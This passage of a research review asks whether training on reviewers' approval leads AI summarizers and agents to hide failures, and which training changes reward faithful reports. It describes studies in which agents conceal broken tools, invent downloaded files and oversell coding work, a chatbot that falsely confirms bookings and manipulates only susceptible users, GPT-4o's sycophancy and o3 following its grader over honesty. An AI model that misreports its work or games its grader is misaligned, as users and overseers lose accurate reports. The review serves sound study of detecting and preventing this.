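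The participants in Ding and colleagues' study could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but did so for only about 10% of the answers that had citations (193 of 1,976). They had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because doubt had led them to check. Random citations did worse here than invalid ones did in Li and Aral's experiment, which may be because a page from somebody else's question is easy to recognize as irrelevant.

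A summary of the test log could cite line numbers in the same way. The citations would help a reviewer who opened the log catch a false "no problems", but they would make the claim more convincing to anyone who didn't.

### Good news

If reviewers like to hear that nothing is wrong, a summarizer has a direct incentive to hide a failed backup. But good news is the feature with the least evidence that it wins approval. No published study appears to have compared how people without the source rate two otherwise similar summaries, one that reports a problem and one that reports none.

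The closest findings do not answer this question directly. Chen and colleagues scored each answer for positive sentiment and counted phrases of praise or validation. Both are measures of wording, and a summary can report a failed backup in cheerful words. They also cite a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people prefer responses that agree with them. A summary reporting "no problems" would agree with an engineer who expects the backup to work, but not with one who suspects a fault. In the closest of the experiments described earlier, a shopping chatbot satisfied its customers by inventing product features, but those customers were language models.

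Reviewers might even prefer bad news. A report that names a specific fault may look more diligent than one that just says all is well, and it gives the reviewer something to do.

Reviewers may also approve of good news more often because it is more often true, as in the earlier example of the well-calibrated reviewer. An experiment could separate this from a liking for good news by telling raters how often reassuring and worrying summaries had proved correct. If both had been equally reliable and raters still scored the reassuring ones higher, a liking for good news would explain the difference.

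### What people say they value

Choosing reviewers who care about accuracy may not prevent these biases, since the people in Chen and colleagues' data already said they cared about it. Before they rated anything, they gave "factual and informative" responses an average importance of 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. The survey had no question about length.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who said they cared more about a quality also rewarded it more in their ratings. They measured each quality from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalized words as a sign of factual content. People's stated priorities made almost no difference to how much they rewarded these measures, with an average effect of 0.09 rating points (standard error 0.08).

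The researchers then replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the model that had written the answer. This time stated priorities did matter, with an average effect of 0.85 points (standard error 0.23). People who put factual answers first tended to favor models that others perceived as factual.

Reviewers who say they value accuracy are sincere, but they reward the accuracy they perceive, which depends partly on length. A reviewer could therefore put accuracy first and still prefer a long false summary to a short true one.

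Specific complaints were more informative than general priorities. People who often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, but the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in such requests reduced the 5.56-point reward for length by 0.78 points.

### Graders who have the source

Reviewers who have the source may not check every claim against it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that finding the relevant evidence is the most time-consuming part of annotation, and a strict check requires finding it for each sentence.

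*Averaging Bias* examines whether annotators apply such a check. In the four standard datasets it covers, people with access to the source labeled whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models judge each sentence separately, giving 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. If annotators follow the strict rule, their label should match the lowest sentence score. If they go by their general impression, it should be closer to the average.

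Averaging a summary's sentence scores usually matched the human labels better than taking the lowest score. The average correlated more strongly with the labels for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. On the largest dataset, with 20,000 summaries, the most accurate model's average had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, compared with 0.39 for its lowest score.

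This comparison could be misleading, because one misjudged sentence can completely change the lowest score while barely moving the average. The researchers therefore calculated how accurate the models had to be for the conclusion to hold. They checked 492 sentences by hand and found that all five models were accurate enough.

They also looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models rejected at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the dataset. A manual review of a sample confirmed that 61 of 78 rejected sentences were unfaithful to the source.

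Averaging also rewards longer summaries. One false sentence out of three leaves an average score of 0.67, but one out of ten leaves 0.9. A strict grader would reject both summaries, while a grader who averages would be more likely to accept the longer one.

Even experts miss errors. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, three experts who settled their disagreements by discussion found 19 unfaithful summaries that ordinary annotators had passed, but missed 11 that the annotators had caught.

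### From biased ratings to biased training

A bias in ratings affects a trained model only if the reward model learns it and the summarizer can act on it. The earlier formula for the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty shows how strong the effect could then be. Let z be how confident a summary sounds, in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and suppose that z follows a bell curve. If each unit of z adds b to the reward, training changes the average confidence and the KL divergence as follows:

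    new average of z = b / β
    KL divergence    = b² / (2β²)

Suppose that when two summaries differ in confidence by one standard deviation, graders choose the more confident one 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to b = 0.1. With β = 0.05, average confidence would rise by two standard deviations at a KL divergence of only 2. A bias too small to notice in a modest rating study could therefore change the summaries considerably.

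In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the more assertive texts contained more errors. If the same is true of a summarizer's own output, rewarding confidence would make its summaries less accurate.

The calculation assumes that the feature itself causes the approval. Chen and colleagues' length result and the Search Arena coefficients are only correlations, so rewarding longer texts or more citations might not raise approval as much as they suggest. Li and Aral, like Ding and colleagues, did establish causation, but they measured trust, not the ratings that companies use for training. None of the citation studies trained a model on the responses it collected.

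Evidence from training is strongest for length. OpenAI's 2020 models wrote long summaries when trained on a reward biased toward length. Wen and colleagues found that reviewers accepted wrong answers more often after training, which is evidence for persuasiveness in general, subject to the reservations already described.

Hosking and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence about confidence. They compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The models also differed in size, training data and other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. But Command's results show that a model can earn good ratings while sounding less assertive.

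## Do deployed systems write summaries that hide errors, and is approval the cause?

An AI agent ends a job with a message that summarizes the record of its commands, results and errors. The user often reads only this message.

Released agents write final messages that hide failures, both in staged tests and in real use. It is much harder to show that training on approval caused this, because the agents also went through other kinds of training that could have had the same effect.

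### Staged failures

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents simple jobs and then made the jobs impossible. The title comes from management research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. The researchers define upward deception with an inequality:

    Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the full record of what happened. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the inequality holds only when the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so an agent that sincerely mistook a failure for a success would also meet it.

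The 200 tasks involved reading, finding or downloading files in fields such as medicine, law and economics. Guo and colleagues gave them to 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 judged the results, including its own.

| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
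| The file lacked the necessary information | Answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one sat beside it | Used the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| There was no download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30.0–97.5% |
| There was no download tool | Created a fake file | 22.3% | 5.0–42.5% |
| The document did not exist online | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
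| The document did not exist online | Created a fake file | 45.0% | 0–70.0% |

The judge was lenient about made-up content. An agent that guessed an answer or made up a file counted as honest if it disclosed this anywhere, even through a hint inside the file. In the worst cases, agents wrote a document themselves, saved it under the requested name and then analyzed it as if they had downloaded it.

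GPT-5 reported the failure every time the document did not exist. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had trained it specifically against deception. But it hid 62.5% of the reading tool's failures, and 72.5% of the failed downloads when it had no download tool. Whatever led it to report missing documents did not carry over to these similar situations.

These rates apply only to tasks that could not succeed, so they don't show how often agents mislead people in ordinary work, where most tools function. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

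### Real coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from the research lab's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions recorded by open-source developers. The researchers looked for what they call overselling, which occurs when a reasonable user reading only the agent's messages would think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record supports. It takes three forms:

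- Unwarranted certainty: the agent reports that something works without having been able to check. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the link was on a page behind a login that the agent could not pass.
- Omitted errors: a command fails or times out, and the agent's message leaves this out while reporting success.
- Inflated completion: the agent claims work or checks that never took place. One agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

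An agent's claim counted only if the agent could easily have made an accurate statement instead. A warning excused the agent only if it named the specific gap, and a claim still counted if the agent later corrected it.

Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of the 4,788 SWE-chat sessions it assessed and in 5.7% of 3,627 of its own sessions. It classed 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of its own as severe, meaning the overselling was blatant or had serious consequences, such as hiding that untested code had gone live. The lab doesn't explain the large gap between the two groups, which probably differed in their users, tasks and models.

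The 34.7% figure counts any session with at least one unsupported claim, even on a side issue, so it is not the share of closing reports that are false. The menu link counted, although Transluce considered it a close call.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, made these judgments. The researchers refined its instructions on 100 random sessions, compared its verdicts with a small set they had labeled by hand, and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against the verdicts of severe overselling. They did not publish an accuracy rate for the classifier. They checked the severe verdicts most closely, so the 1.8% figure is more reliable than the 34.7% figure.

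The classifier also had trouble detecting omissions, because finding one can require checking the whole transcript. Its count is therefore probably least complete for this kind of error, which is the most important kind in the test-log example, where the summary never mentions a failed backup.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had misreported its own work. Two experts reviewed 200 of the episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. Problems of all kinds became less frequent over the period studied, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

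Tang and colleagues relied on complaints, so they could count only the false reports that somebody noticed.

Laboratories' own tests suggest that newer models misreport less. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's account of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic has since released a newer model, described in its September *System Card* (2026). Transluce found overselling in 39.6% of the real sessions that used Sonnet 4.6, so the test and the field data must differ in what they count or in how difficult the situations were, and can't be compared directly.

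### What approval can teach

The best-documented case of user approval affecting a released product is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering, whose reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

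Approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the new model before release. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model, and the company's other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it because of the users' response. A developer that uses approval both to train a model and to test it can mistake a growing fault for an improvement.

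The episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the flattery. The same update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats, and OpenAI says using memory can make flattery worse. OpenAI's account doesn't describe a version of the update without the ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, directly tested how approval affects false reports. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, and the researchers selected those with the best and worst ratings. They then trained the chatbot to give more replies like those in the best conversations and fewer like those in the worst.

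In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a restaurant or a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. The chatbot learned in training to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a published example, it told a couple that their anniversary table was booked for 7:30 on Friday, September 13, although the error message included a warning not to provide false information. In other conversations, it tried to talk users out of the trip after the booking had failed, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

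This result is hard to attribute to anything except approval. The error message came immediately before the reply, so the chatbot had not lost track of it. No booking could succeed, so training could have rewarded the chatbot only for getting a good reaction to its message.

Williams and colleagues also found that such behavior can be selective. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who tested it on typical users might find nothing wrong.

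The users were language models, however, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. A real couple would discover the missing reservation at the restaurant, but their thumbs-up would probably already be in the training data unless the company waited for the outcome before collecting ratings. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce false reports of success, but not that it produced the ones in Transluce's data.

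### Models that follow their grader

Approval from people may not be necessary. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They asked whether the model did what its developers wanted or whatever it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward.

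These two motives usually lead to the same behavior, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents had to set the grader against the leadership because models in earlier trials had assumed that different authorities wanted the same thing. A model told only about the grader's preference might therefore have followed it believing that the developers shared it.

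Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

| Stage of the o3 run | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward completion | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any of these documents. Telling it that the grader rewarded completion made little difference, but telling it that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behavior.

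Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late version was simply more suggestible than the earlier one, using harmless coding habits such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Over the run, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two of the other authorities, its choices changed comparatively little.

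This suggests that a model trained to score well can learn to be honest only when the grader rewards honesty. That would matter a great deal if the grader saw only a closing report. But the graders in the documents were automated and scored code, and the experiment did not vary what a grader could see. OpenAI never released these versions of o3, so the percentages do not describe a released product.

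### Rival explanations

Misleading reports may have at least three causes other than training on approval from people who read only the report. One is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state unsupported claims as fact. Agents may also lose track of early failures in long sessions, or learn to invent results because their training rewards finished tasks.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A way to test it |
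|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hallucination | Agents report failures that never happened as well as successes that never happened | Count errors in both directions |
| Lost context | Misreporting increases with the distance between the failure and the report | Repeat the error message just before the agent writes its report |
| Rewards for finishing tasks | Agents invent results where an automatic check expects an answer, but have no reason to embellish work that has already passed | Train on automatic checks alone and see whether reports get worse |
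| Approval from people who see only the report | Agents overstate whatever the reader can't check, even when the main task succeeded | Vary whether the graders can see the record |

Hallucination can't easily explain cases where an agent had evidently noticed the problem. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, an agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Guo and colleagues added a tool solely for reporting failure. In the tasks with a broken reading tool, unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25%. An agent has to recognize a failure to report it, so these agents must have been able to recognize most of the failures, although the new tool may have prompted them to look.

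The direction of the errors would be more informative, but the field studies can't show it. Transluce counted only claims that made the work look better than it was. Tang and colleagues relied on complaints, and users may have little reason to complain about an agent that underrates its own work. Transluce could rerun its classifier to count claims that made the work look worse than it was. If agents understated their work as often as they overstated it, neither kind of reward would be needed to explain the errors. If they overstated it more often, that would fit both kinds of reward but wouldn't entirely rule out hallucination, since a model that learned from people's accounts of finished work might tend to report success anyway.

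Lost context probably matters more in long coding sessions than in Guo and colleagues' simple tasks. When the researchers removed the job that followed the download, the rate of unreported failures fell from 90% to 70% for a DeepSeek model, but only from 62.5% to 60% for GLM-4.5. Later work may therefore make models somewhat less likely to report an earlier failure, but most failures went unreported even without it.

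Rewards for finishing tasks would explain the staged failures particularly well. Suppose that during training, an automatic checker gives 1 point for the right choice among four options and nothing for any other reply. An agent that can't open the file earns 0.25 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting the problem, so guessing is the better strategy even if nobody approves of its prose. When Guo and colleagues stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, the DeepSeek model's rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, and the other two models' rates also fell by more than 20 percentage points. The o3 experiment also supports this explanation, because sensitivity to the grader increased during a run aimed at capabilities.

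Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered their rates of hidden failure from 64–83% to 25–50%. Some of the misreporting may therefore come from uncertainty about what the user wants, which is compatible with any of the explanations.

Approval has a clearer advantage as an explanation when an agent embellishes work that succeeded. A checker that runs tests on finished code doesn't read the closing message, so an agent gains nothing from it by claiming that it also checked the menu. A person who reads only the message may be impressed, especially since rating studies have found a preference for confident text. Transluce's definition includes false claims about side issues in sessions where the agent did the main job properly, but its published totals don't separate them. Sorting the sessions by whether the main task succeeded would be an easy first test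 of this explanation.

Researchers could also adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by training an agent on invented documents that describe graders as reading either only the closing message or the whole record. If the agent omitted more errors after training on the first set, that would show that its honesty depends on what it believes graders can see. A null result would be less informative, because the agent might have learned to write reassuring reports out of habit, without any belief about graders.

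Researchers could learn more by running the experiment proposed earlier for summarizers on copies of one agent, with an added group trained only on automatic checks of the work. If misreporting increased only in the copies whose graders saw nothing but the report, that kind of approval would be the likely cause. If it increased just as much under automatic checks, rewards for finishing tasks would be enough to explain it. If training made no difference in any group, the misreporting must have come from hallucination, lost context or earlier training.

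Even a clear result would show only what each kind of reward can do. To explain a particular released agent's behavior, its developer would have to repeat the original training with one reward removed at a time. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the training data or know how much weight each reward carried.

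## Which changes to training make faithful summaries pay?

In the test-log example, on a night with a fault, a false "no problems" gets a score of 0.8 and an honest report gets 0.6. A company can respond by training less hard on these scores, but that doesn't correct the grader. To correct it, the company has to change how it produces the scores so that the honest report scores higher.

### A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop

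By the formula given earlier, training raises the rate of false reassurance on fault nights from 10% to 45% with a β of 0.1, but only to 12% with a β of 1. Raising β takes no setup work, but it limits good changes as much as bad ones. If reviewers also gave an extra 0.2 for a clearer layout that the starting model used 10% of the time, training with a β of 1 would raise its use to only 12%.

Stopping early has a similar effect, but approval from reviewers who never open the log may not show when to stop. There may also be no good time to stop. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the true value of the advice fell throughout training on immediate ratings, so even a short run did some harm.

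The company could at least measure the damage by planting known faults in 100 logs and counting the summaries that falsely reassure the reader. If the true rate were 10%, the estimate would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a rise to 25%.

### Rewards computed from the source

A program that reads both the source and the summary can do part of the reviewer's job. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. They trained summarizers on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles that uses each article's opening sentence as its reference summary. These sentences often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article. Earlier researchers had found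 that the rest of the article supported only about 20% of them, so models that imitated them learned to make things up.

The reward combined the classifier's verdict with a KL term:

    reward = (1 − α) log Pr(x entails y) + α log[ π_start(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

As before, x is the source and y is the summary. The first logarithm is −0.11 if the classifier assigns a 90% probability that the article supports the summary, and −2.3 if it assigns 10%. The weight α plays the same role as β.

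Human raters then checked summaries of 100 articles and rejected any that departed even slightly from the article. They judged 27.3% of the summaries fully supported when the model had learned only by imitation, 56.6% after reinforcement learning with an α of 0.1, and 39.0% with an α of 0.2. The researchers also sampled less randomly in the 0.2 run, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference, but the result is consistent with a stronger penalty holding back improvements.

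Some of the gain came from giving less information. The average summary shrank from about 22 tokens to 18. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime for which two people had been arrested. In 13, it had used vaguer wording, such as writing that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to half the length of the references.

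Raters nevertheless thought that the larger model's summaries had become more relevant and more concise. Losing a doubtful detail may be a good trade in a one-sentence news summary, but it is riskier in a summary of a test log. An entailment reward would penalize a false "no problems" if the classifier could find the failed restore among thousands of lines. It would not penalize a paragraph that described the login tests accurately and left out the backup.

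An entailment reward removes some grader error but introduces a new kind of error, because the classifier also makes mistakes. It approved 94.7% of the best model's summaries on the full test set, far more than the human raters accepted in their sample. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without a job title, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. He had held such a post, and Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier let similar additions through because of its background knowledge.

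Newer work tries to correct both weaknesses. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) replaces the single classifier with several measures of consistency. This can help where the measures make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake they share.

*SUMONE* (2026) rewards coverage directly. It trains a summarizer for the memory of AI agents by hiding blocks of the original history and having a model rebuild them from the summary. A judge model compares each rebuilt block with the real one. The reward is

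    R(S) = (1/|Ω|) Σ (r_i + p_i) − λ |S| / L_max

Ω is the set of hidden blocks. For block i, r_i is the share of its content that the model recovered, and p_i is the share of the reconstruction that the real block supports. The last term penalizes the summary's length, |S|, as a fraction of the maximum length, L_max.

This reward penalizes omissions, but it weights every block equally. Suppose a log has 400 blocks and only one records the failed backup. Leaving out that block lowers the reward by at most 2/400, or 0.005 points, on average. If λ is 0.1 and the limit is 100 words, including a ten-word sentence about the backup lowers the reward by 0.01 points, so the summarizer scores higher without it. The company could give important blocks more weight, but someone would have to decide which blocks are important.

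Rewarding coverage alone can also make a summary less accurate. *MaxIM* (2026) describes a summarizer that keeps updating its summary, with separate rewards for sufficient information, consistency and success on a final task. When the researchers dropped the consistency reward, the contradiction rate on conversations from the WildChat collection rose from 4.27% to 6.48%, because the reward for sufficient information favored speculative claims. Accuracy on a task built from scientific papers fell by almost 15 percentage points, to 51.5%. A version without the task reward had the most contradictions, at 10.53%.

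### Checking a sample of the summaries

The company could instead have somebody open the log for a random sample of summaries. Let q be the share that it checks and c the score that it gives to a false reassurance once caught. An honest fault report still earns 0.6. On a night with a fault, honesty pays when

    0.8 (1 − q) + c q < 0.6,   that is, when   q > 0.2 / (0.8 − c)

If a false reassurance scores 0 when caught, honest summaries score higher on average once the company checks more than 25% of the summaries. If it scores −4 when caught, that threshold falls to about 4%. For 10,000 summaries, this reduces the number of logs that someone must open from 2,500 to about 420.

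The company could also score checked summaries at their true value, 1 for a faithful summary and −2 for a false reassurance. An honest fault report would then score higher on average than a false reassurance if the company checked more than 6.25% of summaries, partly because a check would raise the honest report's score.

Above the threshold, training makes false reassurance rarer. With 10% of summaries checked, a score of −4 and a β of 0.1, false reassurance would fall from 10% of fault nights to less than 1%.

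#### Why the reward model needs the log

These thresholds apply only if the reward model receives the log. A reward model that receives only the summary must give "no problems" the same score every night. In the example, 3 out of every 73 "no problems" summaries from the starting model are false. With 10% checked and a score of −4 for the false ones caught, "no problems" scores 0.78 on average, so a false one still scores higher than an honest fault report. Even if the summarizer wrote "no problems" every night, the average would fall only to 0.66.

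Checking 20% would lower the average score of a summarizer that always reassures to 0.51. But a true report of a night without faults would then also score 0.51, and the summarizer could score 0.6 by inventing a fault.

With the log as an input, the reward model can give low scores only to false reassurances, but first it has to learn to recognize them. Over 10,000 nights, the starting model would write about 300 false reassurances, and checking 4.2% of the summaries would catch 12 or 13. That is very few, since reward models in OpenAI's 2022 experiments hardly beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. So even if a harsh score makes up for infrequent checks in the arithmetic, the reward model can still have too few examples to learn from. Logs with planted faults would provide more with little effort.

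Checks should also be unpredictable, because a summarizer could learn which kinds of log nobody opens and misreport those. In a similar way, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to mislead only the users who would reward it for doing so.

Lang and colleagues suggest a similar mix of expensive feedback from people who see everything and cheap feedback from people who don't. Nobody appears to have tested the thresholds on a summarizer in training.

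### Rewards from consequences

A reviewer who never reads the log may still find out later whether the backup worked. Liang and colleagues' method, described earlier, uses such knowledge by asking for ratings after a simulated outcome. To explain why this helps, they compare two estimates of how well things will turn out for the user. The foresight estimate is the user's own prediction, based on what they believe after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. The hindsight estimate takes the outcome from a separate model of the world.

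The outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. Even the chatbot's own underlying model can simulate them, as long as the simulation does not receive the conversation. Its mistakes then don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't exploit them by giving a more appealing account.

Liang and colleagues tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped for a product with a stated requirement, rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again.

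| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

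Some of the benefit carried over to summaries. On the summarization part of a hallucination benchmark, the original model scored 0.42, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the model trained with hindsight scored 0.51, although the researchers had trained the last two only on shopping.

For the test log, the natural outcome to use is an attempt to restore the backup. If engineers need a particular night's backup only 2% of the time, they will discover a false reassurance only 2% of the time. That is below the 4% threshold, so even with a score of −4, honesty would not earn a higher average score. The company could also spot-check by attempting restores at random, which would perhaps be cheaper than reading logs.

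Feedback after the fact is also better at exposing false reassurance than false alarms. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. Similarly, an engineer who reruns a backup because of a false alarm may never find out that the first one was fine. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

When the correct decision is known in advance, the company doesn't have to wait. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a system in which one model summarizes a post and another uses the summary to decide whether the post breaks a platform's rules. The summarizer earned 1 if the decision was correct and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty. The researchers had prepared an extra reward for faithfulness but set its weight to zero because they found the summaries stayed faithful without it. They note that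 it may be useful if the summarizer hallucinates. If a post breaks a rule, a summary that invents a different violation could still lead to the correct decision and earn full reward.

### Two advisers instead of one

A second model that has read the log and argues against the summary might help a reviewer judge it better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not see. The stories came from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues used in their experiment.

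In one arrangement, called consultancy, a single model could read the story and argued for one answer, and in half the cases that answer was wrong. The judge could ask it questions. In the other, two models that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The researchers limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words so that judges with two advisers would not get more information.

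| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer. For comparison, a language model that could read the story was correct 92.5% of the time.

Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that a second model, which also had no access to the story, rated most convincing. The judge's accuracy fell as a single adviser became more persuasive but rose as debaters did. A single adviser selected for approval is much like a summarizer trained on approval, so this is further evidence that rewarding approval misleads reviewers when nobody can contradict the summarizer. However, the researchers selected among finished arguments and did not train the advisers.

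Debate worked because persuasion helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. This depended partly on software that marked a quotation from the story as verified only if it matched the text exactly. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. Language-model judges were less accurate with arguments alone than with both arguments and quotations. They were most accurate with quotations alone, because free argument gave more help to the debater with the wrong answer.

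Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different version of the story, and a judge who had not read it could not tell. A quotation that matches the source can still mislead. For example, the line "backup restored" in a test log might describe an earlier attempt, and the opponent would need to find and quote the later failure. In debates, human judges' most common mistakes came after weak arguments for the correct answer, usually with badly chosen quotations.

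A debate over the test log would reduce grader error, including errors caused by omissions, because the opponent could quote the line about the backup. But two models would have to read every log, and the reviewer would read up to 900 words instead of one paragraph. Letting human judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy, so the company could skip that step. It could also send doubtful cases to someone who has the log. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judgments made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%.

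All the debaters had gone through RLHF, which tends to make models honest, and the researchers do not know whether debate would work with deceptive models. Kenton and colleagues have since found that debate training reduces reward hacking, but their judge had full access to the work, so the result is weaker evidence about debate when the judge lacks the source.

### Critiques for reviewers who have the source

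A reviewer who opens the log may still miss the fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured how often people miss flaws in summaries and whether a model's criticisms help. Their labelers read summaries that answered a question about a passage of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens. Other labelers had written some of these summaries to be misleading, with a flaw that was hard to detect.

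Labelers who worked alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Labelers who also saw eight criticisms written by a model found it 45% of the time. The people who had written the misleading summaries considered 71% of the criticisms valid when labelers had assistance and 73% when they did not, so labelers were not just accepting whatever the model suggested. Assisted labelers took slightly longer, mainly because they wrote down more flaws.

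With assistance, labelers found a flaw in 78% of ordinary model-written summaries, up from 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The largest increase was in criticisms of missing information, a flaw that an entailment reward does not penalize.

These detection rates change the spot-check thresholds. If a reviewer misses the fault and the false reassurance keeps its 0.8, the company has to check more summaries before honesty pays:

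| Score for a caught false reassurance | Reviewer finds every fault | Reviewer finds 45% | Reviewer finds 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 56% | 93% |
| −2 | 7% | 16% | 26% |
| −4 | 4% | 9% | 15% |

A failed backup may be easier to find than a deliberately hidden flaw, especially if the reviewer knows what to search for. But a test log is much longer than these passages.

Saunders and colleagues did not train a summarizer on the assisted ratings. They trained their models only to imitate human critics, and did not know whether the results would hold with reinforcement learning. Their models also seemed to recognize more flaws than they could explain to a person, with no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models. If the summarizer and the critic come from the same model and training has made the critic as reassuring as the summarizer, the critic may fail to report the fault that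 matters.

### Separate rewards for confessing

The methods described so far try to make the summary itself more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get a second, more honest report. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed each one. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

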